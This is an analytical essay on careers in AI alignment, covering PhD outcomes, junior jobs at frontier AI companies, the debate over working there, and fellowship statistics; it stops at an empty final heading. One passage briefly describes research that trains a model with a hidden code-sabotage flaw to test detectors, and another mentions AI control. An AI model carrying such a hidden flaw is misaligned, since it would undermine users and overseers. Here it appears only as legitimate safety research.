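The official median of 5.7 years understates how long people spend in graduate school, because many do a master's degree first. The median person who received a US computing doctorate in 2024 had started graduate school seven years earlier and was almost 31, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports that the median time from starting graduate school to receiving the doctorate fell from 7.8 years in 2018 to 7 in 2023.

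Completion rates are harder to estimate. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, a systematic review, cites estimates that 30% to 50% of doctoral candidates across all fields drop out. There doesn't seem to be a recent figure for computer science. Even a reliable one would be hard to interpret, because universities would count students who leave for something better as dropouts. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes a student with no professional experience who left the University of Chicago's PhD program for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance.

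Figures for publications per student also seem to be missing. Gleave guesses that students attempt ten projects in five years, but some of those will never become papers.

PhD graduates' first jobs are better documented. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* asks university departments in the US and Canada where their graduates went. NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* draws on a survey of the graduates themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers only AI PhDs and takes its data from earlier rounds of the Taulbee Survey, so it isn't independent evidence.

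| Source | Graduates counted | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing Research Association | 1,515 US computing PhDs from 2025 whose type of job is known | 61.7% | 32.2% |
| NCSES | About 1,270 US computing PhDs from 2024 with a definite job, excluding postdocs | 63.0% | 30.3% |
| Stanford HAI | 442 AI PhDs from 2024 in the US and Canada who went into industry, academia or government | 65% | 33% |

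Each figure leaves some people out. Departments didn't know what had become of 578 of the 2,093 graduates in the Taulbee figures. In the NCSES survey, 22% were still looking for a job or further study, and another 20% were going into postdocs. With postdocs included, industry's share of definite plans falls to about 47%.

The share of AI PhDs going into industry also changes from year to year. It fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, as the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145 and the number going into industry stayed about the same (280, then 288). Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. The trend may already have reversed, though. In a group of departments that the Computing Research Association has followed since 2020, industry's share of all computing PhDs fell to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025.

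These sources show that a PhD commonly leads to a job in industry, but not whether it leads to alignment research, because none of them counts alignment jobs. "Industry" includes both a safety team at Anthropic and a team that ranks advertisements. Only 3.1% of the graduates with definite jobs in the NCSES survey were going to nonprofits, which include many small safety organizations.

### Where alignment students go

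There don't seem to be published figures for comparing university alignment groups by their number of PhD students, the papers those students write and the jobs they get. The available information is mostly informal advice. In the comments on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 post, one person says that the University of California, Berkeley, has historically had the largest concentration of people thinking about existential risks from AI. It also has close ties to the Bay Area safety community. The same person recommends Toronto, as well as Harvard and Northeastern in Boston, where active student groups have helped build a community.

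Another participant points to the UK's Centres for Doctoral Training, which admit and train students in cohorts. One, at King's College London, specializes in safe and trusted AI. The participant puts acceptance rates at about 10%.

This advice is about two years old, and a university's strength in alignment can disappear if one or two professors leave for companies. One suggestion in the discussion is to choose an advisor with shared interests first and think about the university second. Applicants can fill in some of the missing data by checking whether an advisor's last five or so students finished, what they published and where they work now. Five people are too few for a reliable success rate, but enough to show whether anyone from the lab has gone into alignment.

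### Fewer places

Getting into a program has become harder. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, applications for computing doctorates rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, mostly because of international applicants. New computer science PhD students peaked at 1,714 in 2021 and numbered 1,446 in 2025, 15% fewer than the year before. Across all the departments that answered the survey, programs made about one offer for every eight applications. Most people apply to several programs, so an applicant's overall chances are better than that.

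The National Academies found that computing programs had enough qualified applicants to admit more students but lacked the money and faculty to train them. Less prestigious programs may even have unfilled places, because many students apply only to the best-known ones.

The cuts continued in 2026. Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* reports that 55 major US research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all fields for fall 2026 than for fall 2025. Applications from abroad fell by 21%, while domestic applications rose by 3%. Miller and Smith mainly blame unpredictable federal research funding. They work for the Association of American Universities, which has an interest in restoring that funding, but their explanation fits the National Academies' earlier finding that money limits the number of places.

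Miller and Smith write that canceled grants have also forced some current PhD students to abandon their thesis work or find a new advisor, sometimes delaying their degree by more than a year. This weakens Gleave's 2024 argument that a PhD student is "basically guaranteed funding". Applicants with an offer should now ask which grant would pay them, when it ends and what the department would do if the grant ended early.

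### Applying while keeping other options open

Applying is a much smaller commitment than doing a PhD, and people can apply before they have decided whether to do one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes this case to junior safety researchers, especially those who have just finished a fellowship and have no firm plans. Applying takes at least a few days of full-time work, and can take a few weeks for someone who applies carefully to many programs. Each application fee is around $80. Many US deadlines fall in early or mid-December for a start the following autumn, so someone who misses a round has to wait another year.

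Suppose an applicant spends three weeks on applications, has a 40% chance of a good offer, and has a 25% chance of still wanting to go when the time comes. Applying then has a 10% chance of saving a year's wait, which averages out to about five weeks saved, so it is worthwhile even for someone who will probably do something else. The benefit shrinks if the applicant would have spent the extra year in a good research job, and the recent cuts have made a good offer less likely. Recommendation letters usually take the longest to arrange, so it makes sense to ask for them first.

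A PhD could give independent researchers several years of more stable funding than short grants do, with roughly the same freedom. One commenter adds that studying in the United States is among the easiest ways to get permission to work there in the long term. Someone with an offer from a strong research team gains less from a PhD.

Students can also leave after they start. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that quitting may upset the advisor and harm the safety community, presumably by making professors less willing to take the next student interested in safety. Applicants with doubts should therefore mention them before accepting a place. Before starting, the former student in Germany decided to reconsider the PhD later and to be prepared to leave. That decision made it easier to quit when the student was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed the work would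 have an impact.

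## What do juniors learn on research teams at large AI companies?

People who skip or quit a PhD often hope to learn research faster at a frontier AI company. What they learn depends heavily on the job. Some staff study how to make models safe and others build safety measures into products, but far more people work on making models more capable.

### Three kinds of job

A junior on a safety research team usually runs experiments within an existing line of research. In one common type of project, the team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to sabotage code, and then checks whether a detection method can find it. A student could do the same with a small open model, but the company researcher can also test whether the method still works on the newest model, and has a manager whose job includes persuading the company to use the results.

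Implementation staff turn such ideas into parts of a product. The hard part is improving one thing without making others worse. Suppose a new training method cuts harmful answers to risky requests from 2% to 0.5%, but the model also starts refusing 5% of harmless chemistry questions. A research paper could present the drop in harmful answers as a success and mention the refusals as a limitation. The implementation team has to fix the refusals before release and check that the model still follows instructions, writes good code and gets its facts right.

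MATS Research concluded from its late-2025 interviews that people can't learn this work outside frontier companies. It also takes senior engineering skills, which usually come from years in industry. Companies mostly fill these jobs from within, so a junior from outside is unlikely to start in one. An outsider with a specialty such as evaluating language models has a better chance of getting a safety research job.

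One suggestion from the interviews was to have fellows propose changes to a large shared codebase, as company engineers do. That would teach them to navigate unfamiliar code and coordinate with others. It probably wouldn't teach them much about the trade-offs, which are hard to reproduce without a real product and its users.

General machine learning jobs teach people to train and run very large models. They may also be an outsider's most realistic way into implementation later. But they give little practice in judging whether a result matters for safety, and the work itself makes AI more capable. In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong forum discussion, an Anthropic employee who does this kind of work says it is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence, but considers the faster AI progress a downside.

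Some jobs don't fit neatly into any of these types. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a large funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that sets out how they should behave. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at the funder and led a research team there, so this example doesn't show that beginners can get such jobs.

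In all these jobs, juniors increasingly have to judge code they didn't write. Some company teams told MATS Research that AI had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. Senior engineers got much more out of the tools because they noticed when an AI agent had produced a bad design. Junior engineers often accepted the agent's code without question, and someone later had to rewrite it. A junior who learns mainly by asking an agent for working code may therefore miss the skill the company most needs. Going through the agent's code with a senior colleague would help, but senior colleagues have the least time to spare.

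### Engineers and scientists

Research engineers mainly build and run experiments, while research scientists are more likely to choose the questions and write up the answers. The difference matters a lot at some companies and very little at others. Most of what is known about it comes from people's recollections in the comments on the 2024 essay by Gleave and colleagues.

Participants said that Google DeepMind, unlike most big AI companies, required research scientists to have a PhD, though it was relaxing that requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people with only a bachelor's degree, sometimes a master's, and occasionally no degree. These recollections are more than two years old, so applicants should check current job advertisements. People without a PhD can also apply for jobs that ask for a "PhD or equivalent experience."

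The 80,000 Hours *AI safety technical research career review* advises strong software engineers to apply right away for jobs as contributors to experimental research, even if they have no background in machine learning. For people who could get into one of the ten best machine learning PhD programs, it describes the PhD as the way to become a research lead.

Gleave and colleagues favor the PhD for future leads partly because company managers are unlikely to give juniors time to explore their own ideas. One participant in the discussion disagreed, and guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills at least as well as most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. They had a vague sense that engineers at DeepMind got less chance to learn research than engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic.

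The two sides are partly comparing different things. "Most PhDs" includes PhDs with an absent advisor and no colleagues who care about alignment, while Gleave means a PhD with a good advisor in a strong department. Gleave and colleagues also accept that some companies and teams would be better than a PhD, and that the best option of one type is usually far better than a typical option of another.

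The rest of the disagreement is about how often an engineer gets to test their own ideas. Suppose an engineer can spend a tenth of their time on this. Over five years of 48 working weeks each, that is 24 weeks, enough for about one project at Gleave's estimate of six months each. A PhD student who switches to their own ideas after two years would have time for six projects. But if an experiment takes only a week, the engineer could test about two dozen ideas and learn a good deal from them, even though the student would test many more. So a company job is probably better training in research taste for someone who works on fast experiments, such as those in mechanistic interpretability, than for someone whose projects take half a year.

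Engineers can also learn by watching their colleagues' projects. A large team runs many at once, more than most PhD students see up close, and an engineer who writes down a prediction for each will find out fairly soon which predictions were wrong. However, this works only if the leads explain why they chose one project over another, and a manager who supervises more than a dozen people may not have time to.

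In the same discussion, an OpenAI engineer without an undergraduate degree said they had taught themselves machine learning and published papers with little mentoring before OpenAI hired them. At OpenAI, their manager mentored them directly, and they sought advice from many other researchers and spent substantial time on their own research directions. That is more freedom than Gleave would predict, but the engineer warned others not to generalize from such an unusual case. Someone who could already publish with little mentoring might have done well almost anywhere.

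### Do companies train beginners or hire people who are already good?

Participants in that discussion also disagreed about whether companies can produce researchers in large numbers. One said academia was the only system that would do so over the next few years. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. The first replied that, from what friends at Google and DeepMind had said, neither seemed like a natural place to turn complete beginners into researchers.

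Google started a one-year residency in 2016 for people who wanted to move into deep learning research, and Facebook (now Meta) and OpenAI later set up their own. Residents earned a salary, worked alongside company researchers and didn't need a PhD. Anthropic's fellowship has a similar purpose but lasts only four months. Residents had time to start another project if their first one failed, which is much harder for a fellow.

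For ordinary jobs, the organizations that MATS Research interviewed mostly hired researchers who could work well on their own from the start, because they had too few senior people to supervise juniors. Some of the larger organizations had senior staff with time to supervise more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. If the same is true of large AI companies, a beginner who can't yet do useful research will rarely be hired, and a junior who is hired could probably have found good research work elsewhere.

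As with fellowships, this makes it hard to separate what a company teaches from whom it hires. A fair comparison would have to follow applicants the company narrowly rejected.

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Fast paths into aligning AI as a machine learning engineer*, report that Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, spent six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview and got a job there as a research engineer. Ziegler thought many other people could do the same. But six weeks was enough for someone already admitted to a Stanford PhD in the subject, and far fewer people were competing for these jobs in 2018.

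### What juniors produce and where they go next

In 2019, Ziegler was the first-listed author of an OpenAI paper on training language models from human preferences, an early version of the method the company later used for ChatGPT. An engineer can therefore do important research within about a year of joining. But several of his coauthors were already established researchers, and the author list doesn't show who chose the question.

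Papers are a poor way to compare company juniors with PhD students. A student has to publish to graduate, whereas a company junior may spend a year on a test that affects a release decision but is never published. Company papers also often have many authors, so it can be hard to tell what a junior contributed. Someone applying for a job can learn more by picking a few of the team's recent papers and asking the most junior authors what they did and whether they helped choose the research question.

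People move in both directions between AI companies and other employers, as Carlsmith's case and two departures from Anthropic in 2026 show. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton describes moving to METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Benton's manager at Anthropic was Evan Hubinger, who has worked on alignment for almost a decade, so Benton had a mentor with more alignment experience than most professors have. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026).

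These moves suggest that experience at a company remains useful to independent organizations, and METR probably benefits from hiring people who have seen how the companies work. They don't show how long a typical junior stays or how many become research leads. Public accounts leave gaps too, because people who resign in protest are more likely to write about their experience than people who stay and get promoted. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used departing employees' equity to pressure them into signing agreements not to criticize the company.

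A company could answer the question by reporting how many of the juniors who joined its safety teams in a given year were still doing safety research three years later, there or elsewhere, and how many were leading projects. An applicant can ask a hiring manager for the same information about one team, and a manager who has kept track of former members should be able to provide it.

### Should a safety-minded beginner work there at all?

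Many people who worry about AI think that working for a frontier company makes the problem worse, even in a safety job. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made this case in an October 2026 open letter to the companies' researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. The letter is also partly a recruitment pitch for LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design, which he writes needs "time, and people like you".

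Many company employees share Bengio's fears. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned with a similar warning, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed it. Benton writes that many former colleagues are terrified by the systems they are building. They feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The Anthropic employee in *Safety researchers should take public stance* would probably quit if large numbers of people at other companies felt the same way, but doesn't think they do.

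One reason to join a large AI company is access to models and computing power that universities lack. The company can also apply a junior's good result directly, whereas an outsider's paper must first reach the right person. The staff are unusually capable, so juniors get useful criticism from many people besides their manager. High pay lets them save, which makes it easier to take risks later.

But plenty of valuable work happens outside these companies. METR and Apollo Research test the companies' models and can dispute their safety claims in public, which employees may not be free to do. Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and the companies later adopted it. Companies may use safety research mainly as publicity, or use safety techniques to make their products more marketable. Reinforcement learning from human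 feedback, the method in Ziegler's paper, was a way to make models behave better, but it was also a breakthrough for commercial chatbots.

### Would someone else take the job?

Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing alignment jobs at large AI companies achieves nothing, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have plenty of talented applicants and will hire someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk. That person will work on whatever gets the current model released, while a worried researcher might choose problems that still matter for much more capable systems. Employees can also influence decisions, and resigning attracts more attention than announcing that you never applied. Halberstadt admits that the same reasoning might seem to justify working on AI capabilities, and has no clear answer to that.

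A commenter replied that if equally good people will fill the jobs anyway, safety-minded researchers can work elsewhere. But the commenter doubted that companies always find such people, and had the impression that some alignment jobs stay empty or go to much weaker candidates. They also thought that METR and the advocacy group Encode probably reduce the risk more per person than most company alignment teams, and that these groups are short of good people too. Halberstadt answered that the essay was for people who would otherwise not work on AI safety at all.

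Both could be right. Suppose an applicant would do 100 units of useful safety work at a company, and the runner-up would do 80, so taking the job adds only 20 units. If the applicant could do 40 units at a nonprofit that would otherwise leave the position empty, the nonprofit is the better choice. If their alternative is an ordinary software job that does nothing for safety, the company is better. This example leaves out what the applicant learns and any harm the job does by helping the company move faster, which could easily exceed 20 units.

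### Quitting and the race between companies

In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) objects to a broader position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters want concerned companies to stop and concerned employees to quit, whatever everyone else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause on AI development but doesn't want to rely on getting one. Without a pause, the companies that take alignment seriously could use any lead over their rivals for a last period of alignment research with very advanced AI. Alexander calls this plan dangerous. It also requires those companies to have good alignment teams, which they won't have if the people who care most have quit.

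Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a pause may well not happen and that people should prepare for that, but he disagrees with Alexander about the effect of quitting. He thinks people who leave and raise the alarm clearly do some good. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to help even without a pause, though he is unsure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is also uncomfortable with Alexander's backup plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he argues that it is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race, since both sides believe they are the good guys and should therefore build powerful AI first.

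The hope of changing a company from within is mostly a reason for experienced staff to join. It is a weak reason for a junior, who has little influence over the company's decisions and may not see its most sensitive information. A junior's resignation would also attract less attention than a well-known researcher's. For juniors, the job's effect on their opinions matters more, and so does what they learn, because it affects the rest of their careers.

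That effect could be large. People tend to move toward the views of those they talk to every day, and employees with company equity get richer if the company succeeds. Someone who has thought about AI risk for one year will probably change their mind more easily than someone who has thought about it for ten. Some of these changes are justified, since people at the company may know things the newcomer doesn't, but it's hard for the newcomer to tell which ones.

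The companies may also influence juniors who don't work for them. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that money, status and social ties draw the safety community too strongly toward cooperating with the companies, and gives the example of junior safety researchers who are cautious about criticizing them. Someone who turns down a company job to stay independent may still hold back criticism if they hope to apply again later.

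Halberstadt advises people to state publicly, before they join, what would make them quit, so that their friends can hold them to it. A junior researcher could add conditions about their training, such as leaving if after two years they have never tested an idea of their own or have drifted into work unrelated to safety. Setting the review date without regard to when their equity vests would help, as would asking someone outside the company to go through the conditions with them.

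## What do research fellowships achieve in a few months?

A fellowship can give beginners some research experience and a reference from their supervisor, both of which employers look for before hiring. Without these, a junior researcher may never get the job that would have provided them. But three months is a short time for research, and many fellows don't have publishable results by the end of the fellowship.

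### From application to offer

MATS seems to have the most detailed public record of any fellowship. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received an offer, or one in 18. Most people could finish the general application in one to two hours, according to MATS (2026). Applicants who advanced faced reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on the mentors they wanted. The process ran from mid-January to as late as early April.

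A language model did much of the early sorting by screening out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and scoring the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. Applicants whose experience was far from the research they wanted to do lost 40% of their research score. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual "streams", which are research agendas each led by one or more mentors. The mentors ranked their own applicants, and about 63 people who did not get an offer went on a waiting list. Applicants could not use language models unless a test or form allowed it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

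The details of the scoring come from an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions dated May 10, 2026. It has its own website, and MATS doesn't seem to have confirmed publicly that its staff wrote it. They probably did, because the analysis uses applications, mentors' ratings and survey replies that an outsider would not have, and its figures of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors match the official ones. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

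### From project to paper

Fellows have to settle on a project quickly. In the stream led by Anthropic staff, described in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try some out for about a week before listing their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched the project is the main mentor. In a cybersecurity stream, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, whereas one biosecurity mentor accepts almost any project in the area that looks useful and feasible. A week of trials takes up a tenth of a ten-week program, but it can keep a fellow from spending half the program on an idea that doesn't work.

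Fellows meet with their mentor and research manager, submit a research plan midway, and present their work at a symposium at the end. According to MATS, technical fellows in the winter 2027 cohort can spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000. For a PhD student who keeps dropping ideas because the experiments cost too much, this funding could be a good reason to apply.

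About 75% of MATS fellows then stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. Most therefore spend at least eight or nine months at MATS, though the main program lasts only 10 to 12 weeks. MATS estimates that extensions account for about 60% of the time fellows spend there. To get an extension, fellows need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also assess their work from the main program without knowing whose it is. About 80% of recent applicants received an extension, according to MATS.

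Fellows seem to need the extra time. MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension, which lasted four months and took 36 of the 50 fellows who applied. These fellows generally felt that they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main program. Many said the extension was often the only time fellows produced work that outsiders could easily judge. About 75% eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. The review also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this figure once as a share of everyone and once as a share of those who published. If the second description is right, about 43% of everyone had such a paper.

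### Do extensions lead to more papers?

MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* tracks alumni publications for more cohorts. It lists how many fellows had at least one publication by May 2026, counting each fellow once, under the last phase they took part in. For instance, cohort 6.0 includes people who left after the main program in summer 2024, while 6.1 includes those who continued into the extension.

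| Cohort | Left after the main program | Continued into the extension | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

The counts leave some people out. For example, Cohort 5 had 63 fellows but only 51 appear here, perhaps because some joined a later cohort or their records didn't match.

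In every cohort, fellows who took an extension were more likely to publish, but this does not show that extensions work, because mentors can already see by the end of the summer which projects are going well. Suppose the 57 people in cohort 6 who published would have done so with or without an extension. If mentors endorsed 31 of them for an extension and only two of the others, 94% of the extension group would publish and 62% of the rest, the same as in the table.

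The extension probably has some effect, since people with another six months of paid research time should finish more papers. It is harder to know whether they finish more than they would have in six months at a safety organization or in a PhD program. Some of those who left early may have taken jobs where they do good research but don't publish it, which would make the extension look better than it is.

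MATS could get a better estimate by using the reviewers' marks to compare fellows who just qualified for an extension with fellows who just missed out, since the two groups should be about equally promising. But if 90 of 120 fellows continue and 80% of applicants succeed, MATS turns down only about 20 people per cohort, so it would need to combine several cohorts.

Figures for whole cohorts aren't skewed by which fellows get extensions, but they are still affected by who gets into MATS. About three quarters of fellows in cohorts 6 and 7 have published. The share is lower for cohort 8, probably because its fellows had had less time to publish. In cohort 9, which took place in winter 2025–26, only 12 of 87 fellows had published by May 2026.

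### Anthropic's results as the program grew

Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows in its first cohort, for six months starting in March 2025. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that more than 80% of them produced papers, and Anthropic said that over 40% later joined the company. By late 2026 the program had taken more than 200 fellows. Over 65% had published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety.

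The fall in the publication rate may mean very little. Suppose 40 of 200 fellows started too recently to have published, and 80% of the other 160 have published. The overall rate would be 64%, even though fellows were publishing as often as before. The original rate also comes from a very small group. If 11 of 13 fellows produced papers, the rate was 85%, and it would have been 69% if two fewer fellows had done so.

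Anthropic has also shortened the program from six months to four, which leaves fellows less time to recover from a failed idea. Rumage reports that it has added workstreams in machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, where fellows may publish at different rates. The company may also have found its best mentors and strongest applicants first, so that later fellows got less help or needed more. The two publication rates may not measure the same thing, since "published work" could include software and blog posts as well as papers. If so, the share of fellows producing papers has fallen by more than the difference between the two rates. Anthropic could clear this up by reporting the share of fellows in each cohort who had a paper within a year of starting.

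The share of fellows who join Anthropic has fallen only slightly, while the number has risen sharply. Over 40% of a first cohort of 13 would be about six people, and 35% of 200 would be 70. A fellowship on this scale is a major route into the company. But the rate at which fellows join is a poor measure of how much they learn, because it also depends on how many jobs are open. It resembles the pass rate of a four-month work trial, and it falls when a fellow turns down Anthropic to join a nonprofit.

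Other fellowships vary in length, weekly hours and whether people work alone. Astra, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation, is much like MATS, with full-time placements under a mentor for a few months. LASR Labs in London puts fellows into small teams that write a paper together. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London run full-time programs of two to three months that include governance as well as technical research. SPAR is part-time and remote, which suits students and people who can't leave a job. Its participants may have only a day or two a week for research, so SPAR's publication rate would be hard to compare with those of the full-time programs.

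Applicants can learn about the field from the programs' project lists. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg) compares the lists from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and treats each project as a mentor's bet on what will matter. Application windows are short, so *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) advises people to fill in the programs' expression-of-interest forms when no applications are open.

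### Where alumni work

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. They had taken part between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, when the program was much smaller, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. MATS reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship in alignment or AI control and 29% doing independent research. Only one respondent was working on AI capabilities at the time of the survey, but two more alumni who replied later were too.

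The people who didn't reply could change this picture a lot. The 72 replies were a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 alumni, and 56 of those who replied (78%) worked on alignment. The true share for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well inside this range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

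When MATS contacted fellows about five months after the spring 2024 extension, three of the 18 who responded had no paid position. Most had hoped to join a frontier AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third were doing independent research, some of them while looking for a permanent job. The common problems were a lack of backup plans and too little technical skill or research experience.

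Newer results look better. In January 2026 MATS reported that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and in June 2026 it clarified that this figure covers people who finished before 2025. The more recent figure, which covers everyone who finished before 2026, is 75%. The drop could easily come from including people who were still looking for their first job. MATS also reports that about 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations. After the 2024 survey, MATS staff said they were looking up where each alumnus worked, since this is usually public. If the current figures come from that work, missing replies should affect them much less.

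These percentages are high partly because MATS selects people who already want to work on AI safety.

### Skill, credentials or contacts?

In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first job interview how the program had helped. The benefit they cited most often was increased research or technical skill (49%), followed by credentials that employers recognize (38%). Only 8% thought MATS had made no difference to their progress.

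A 2025 survey with 123 replies produced a similar order. MATS counted these answers about how the program had made a difference:

| Benefit | Times mentioned |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The analysis nevertheless concludes that connections and credentials matter most. This contradicts the table if each benefit is counted separately, but makes more sense if resume, connections and references are combined, which gives 75 mentions compared with 32 for skill. If respondents could choose more than one answer, though, those 75 mentions could come from as few as 30 people. The survey was also voluntary and attracted the more engaged and successful alumni.

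Fellowship alumni know whether they met a collaborator or got a reference, but they can only guess how much they would have learned elsewhere. They may also prefer to think that they got a job because they had become good at research, even if the employer hired them mainly because of their mentor's reputation.

There is fairly strong evidence that fellows make useful contacts. In the 2024 survey, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, although 15% had made no useful connections of the kinds listed. Peers provided a significant part of the program's value, or the most valuable part, for 82% of alumni, compared with 72% for mentorship. One person said the greatest benefit was a better picture of the field, absorbed from seminars, peers and conversations at parties. Fellows in a remote placement would miss much of this, even with an excellent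 mentor.

Publications can be both evidence of skill and credentials. In the 2024 survey, 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a post on the LessWrong forum. Asked about the program's effect, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. But "possibly" is weak evidence of an effect, and only 8% thought MATS had made the work much better. According to MATS, over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter 2023–24 program, while a lack of mentors and collaborators had become much less of an obstacle. This would make sense if fellows make contacts quickly but take longer to produce papers.

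Some alumni thought they had lost something by taking part. One believed they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their machine learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to work on something unrelated. A third came away feeling they didn't belong in the AI safety community and was less involved afterwards.

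MATS could measure skill more directly by giving fellows similar short research tasks at the start and end, and having graders mark both without knowing which came first. It already uses work tests in admissions, so the extra effort would be modest. People on the waiting list could do the same two tasks for pay, which would show how much applicants improve in three months without MATS.

### Can a fellowship tell who will do well?

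If much of the programs' success comes from choosing good people, the programs should be able to recognize those people in advance. The evidence from MATS suggests that they can do this only roughly.

Applicants to three cohorts, from winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26, took the same commercial coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admissions decisions and with mentors' later ratings. A randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, though, scores were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in cohorts of 57, 70 and 71 fellows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Together, these samples are large enough to rule out a strong positive relationship among people who got in.

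The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. This goes further than the evidence allows, because mentors rated only applicants who were admitted. Someone with a poor coding score usually needed to be unusually good at something else to get in, so the weak coders among the fellows were probably better researchers than weak coders in general. The test could still help to reject people who can't program, even if it doesn't help to choose between two strong applicants.

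Adding other information to the coding score helps somewhat in predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education and experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The accompanying text gives less than 25% for every cohort, but two of these figures are higher.

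Even these figures are probably too high. Each is based on 55 to 67 fellows, and a calculation with many inputs and few people will appear to explain some of the variation by chance. With seven inputs and 55 people, random numbers would appear to explain about 13% of it. The calculation for the earliest cohort used fewer inputs, but chance could still account for most of its 8%.

The ratings may be part of the problem. Mentors score fellows on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. These scores mostly rise and fall together, and MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation. Some fellows may be good at everything, but a mentor who gets on well with a fellow may also score them higher on everything, which no application form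 could predict. A fellow's project matters too, since a good researcher whose idea doesn't work out can have little to show after three months.

Publications are a less subjective outcome. According to MATS, reviewers' scores for an applicant's existing publication record were the strongest predictor of whether the applicant published afterwards in the two most recent cohorts with results. A fellowship can therefore raise its publication rate by admitting people who have already published, without teaching its fellows any more than before.

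A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an applicant lacks research ability. The process seems reasonably good at finding people who are not ready, but according to the second analysis, fine distinctions among the top fifth are "largely guesswork".

### What happened to the people who didn't get in?

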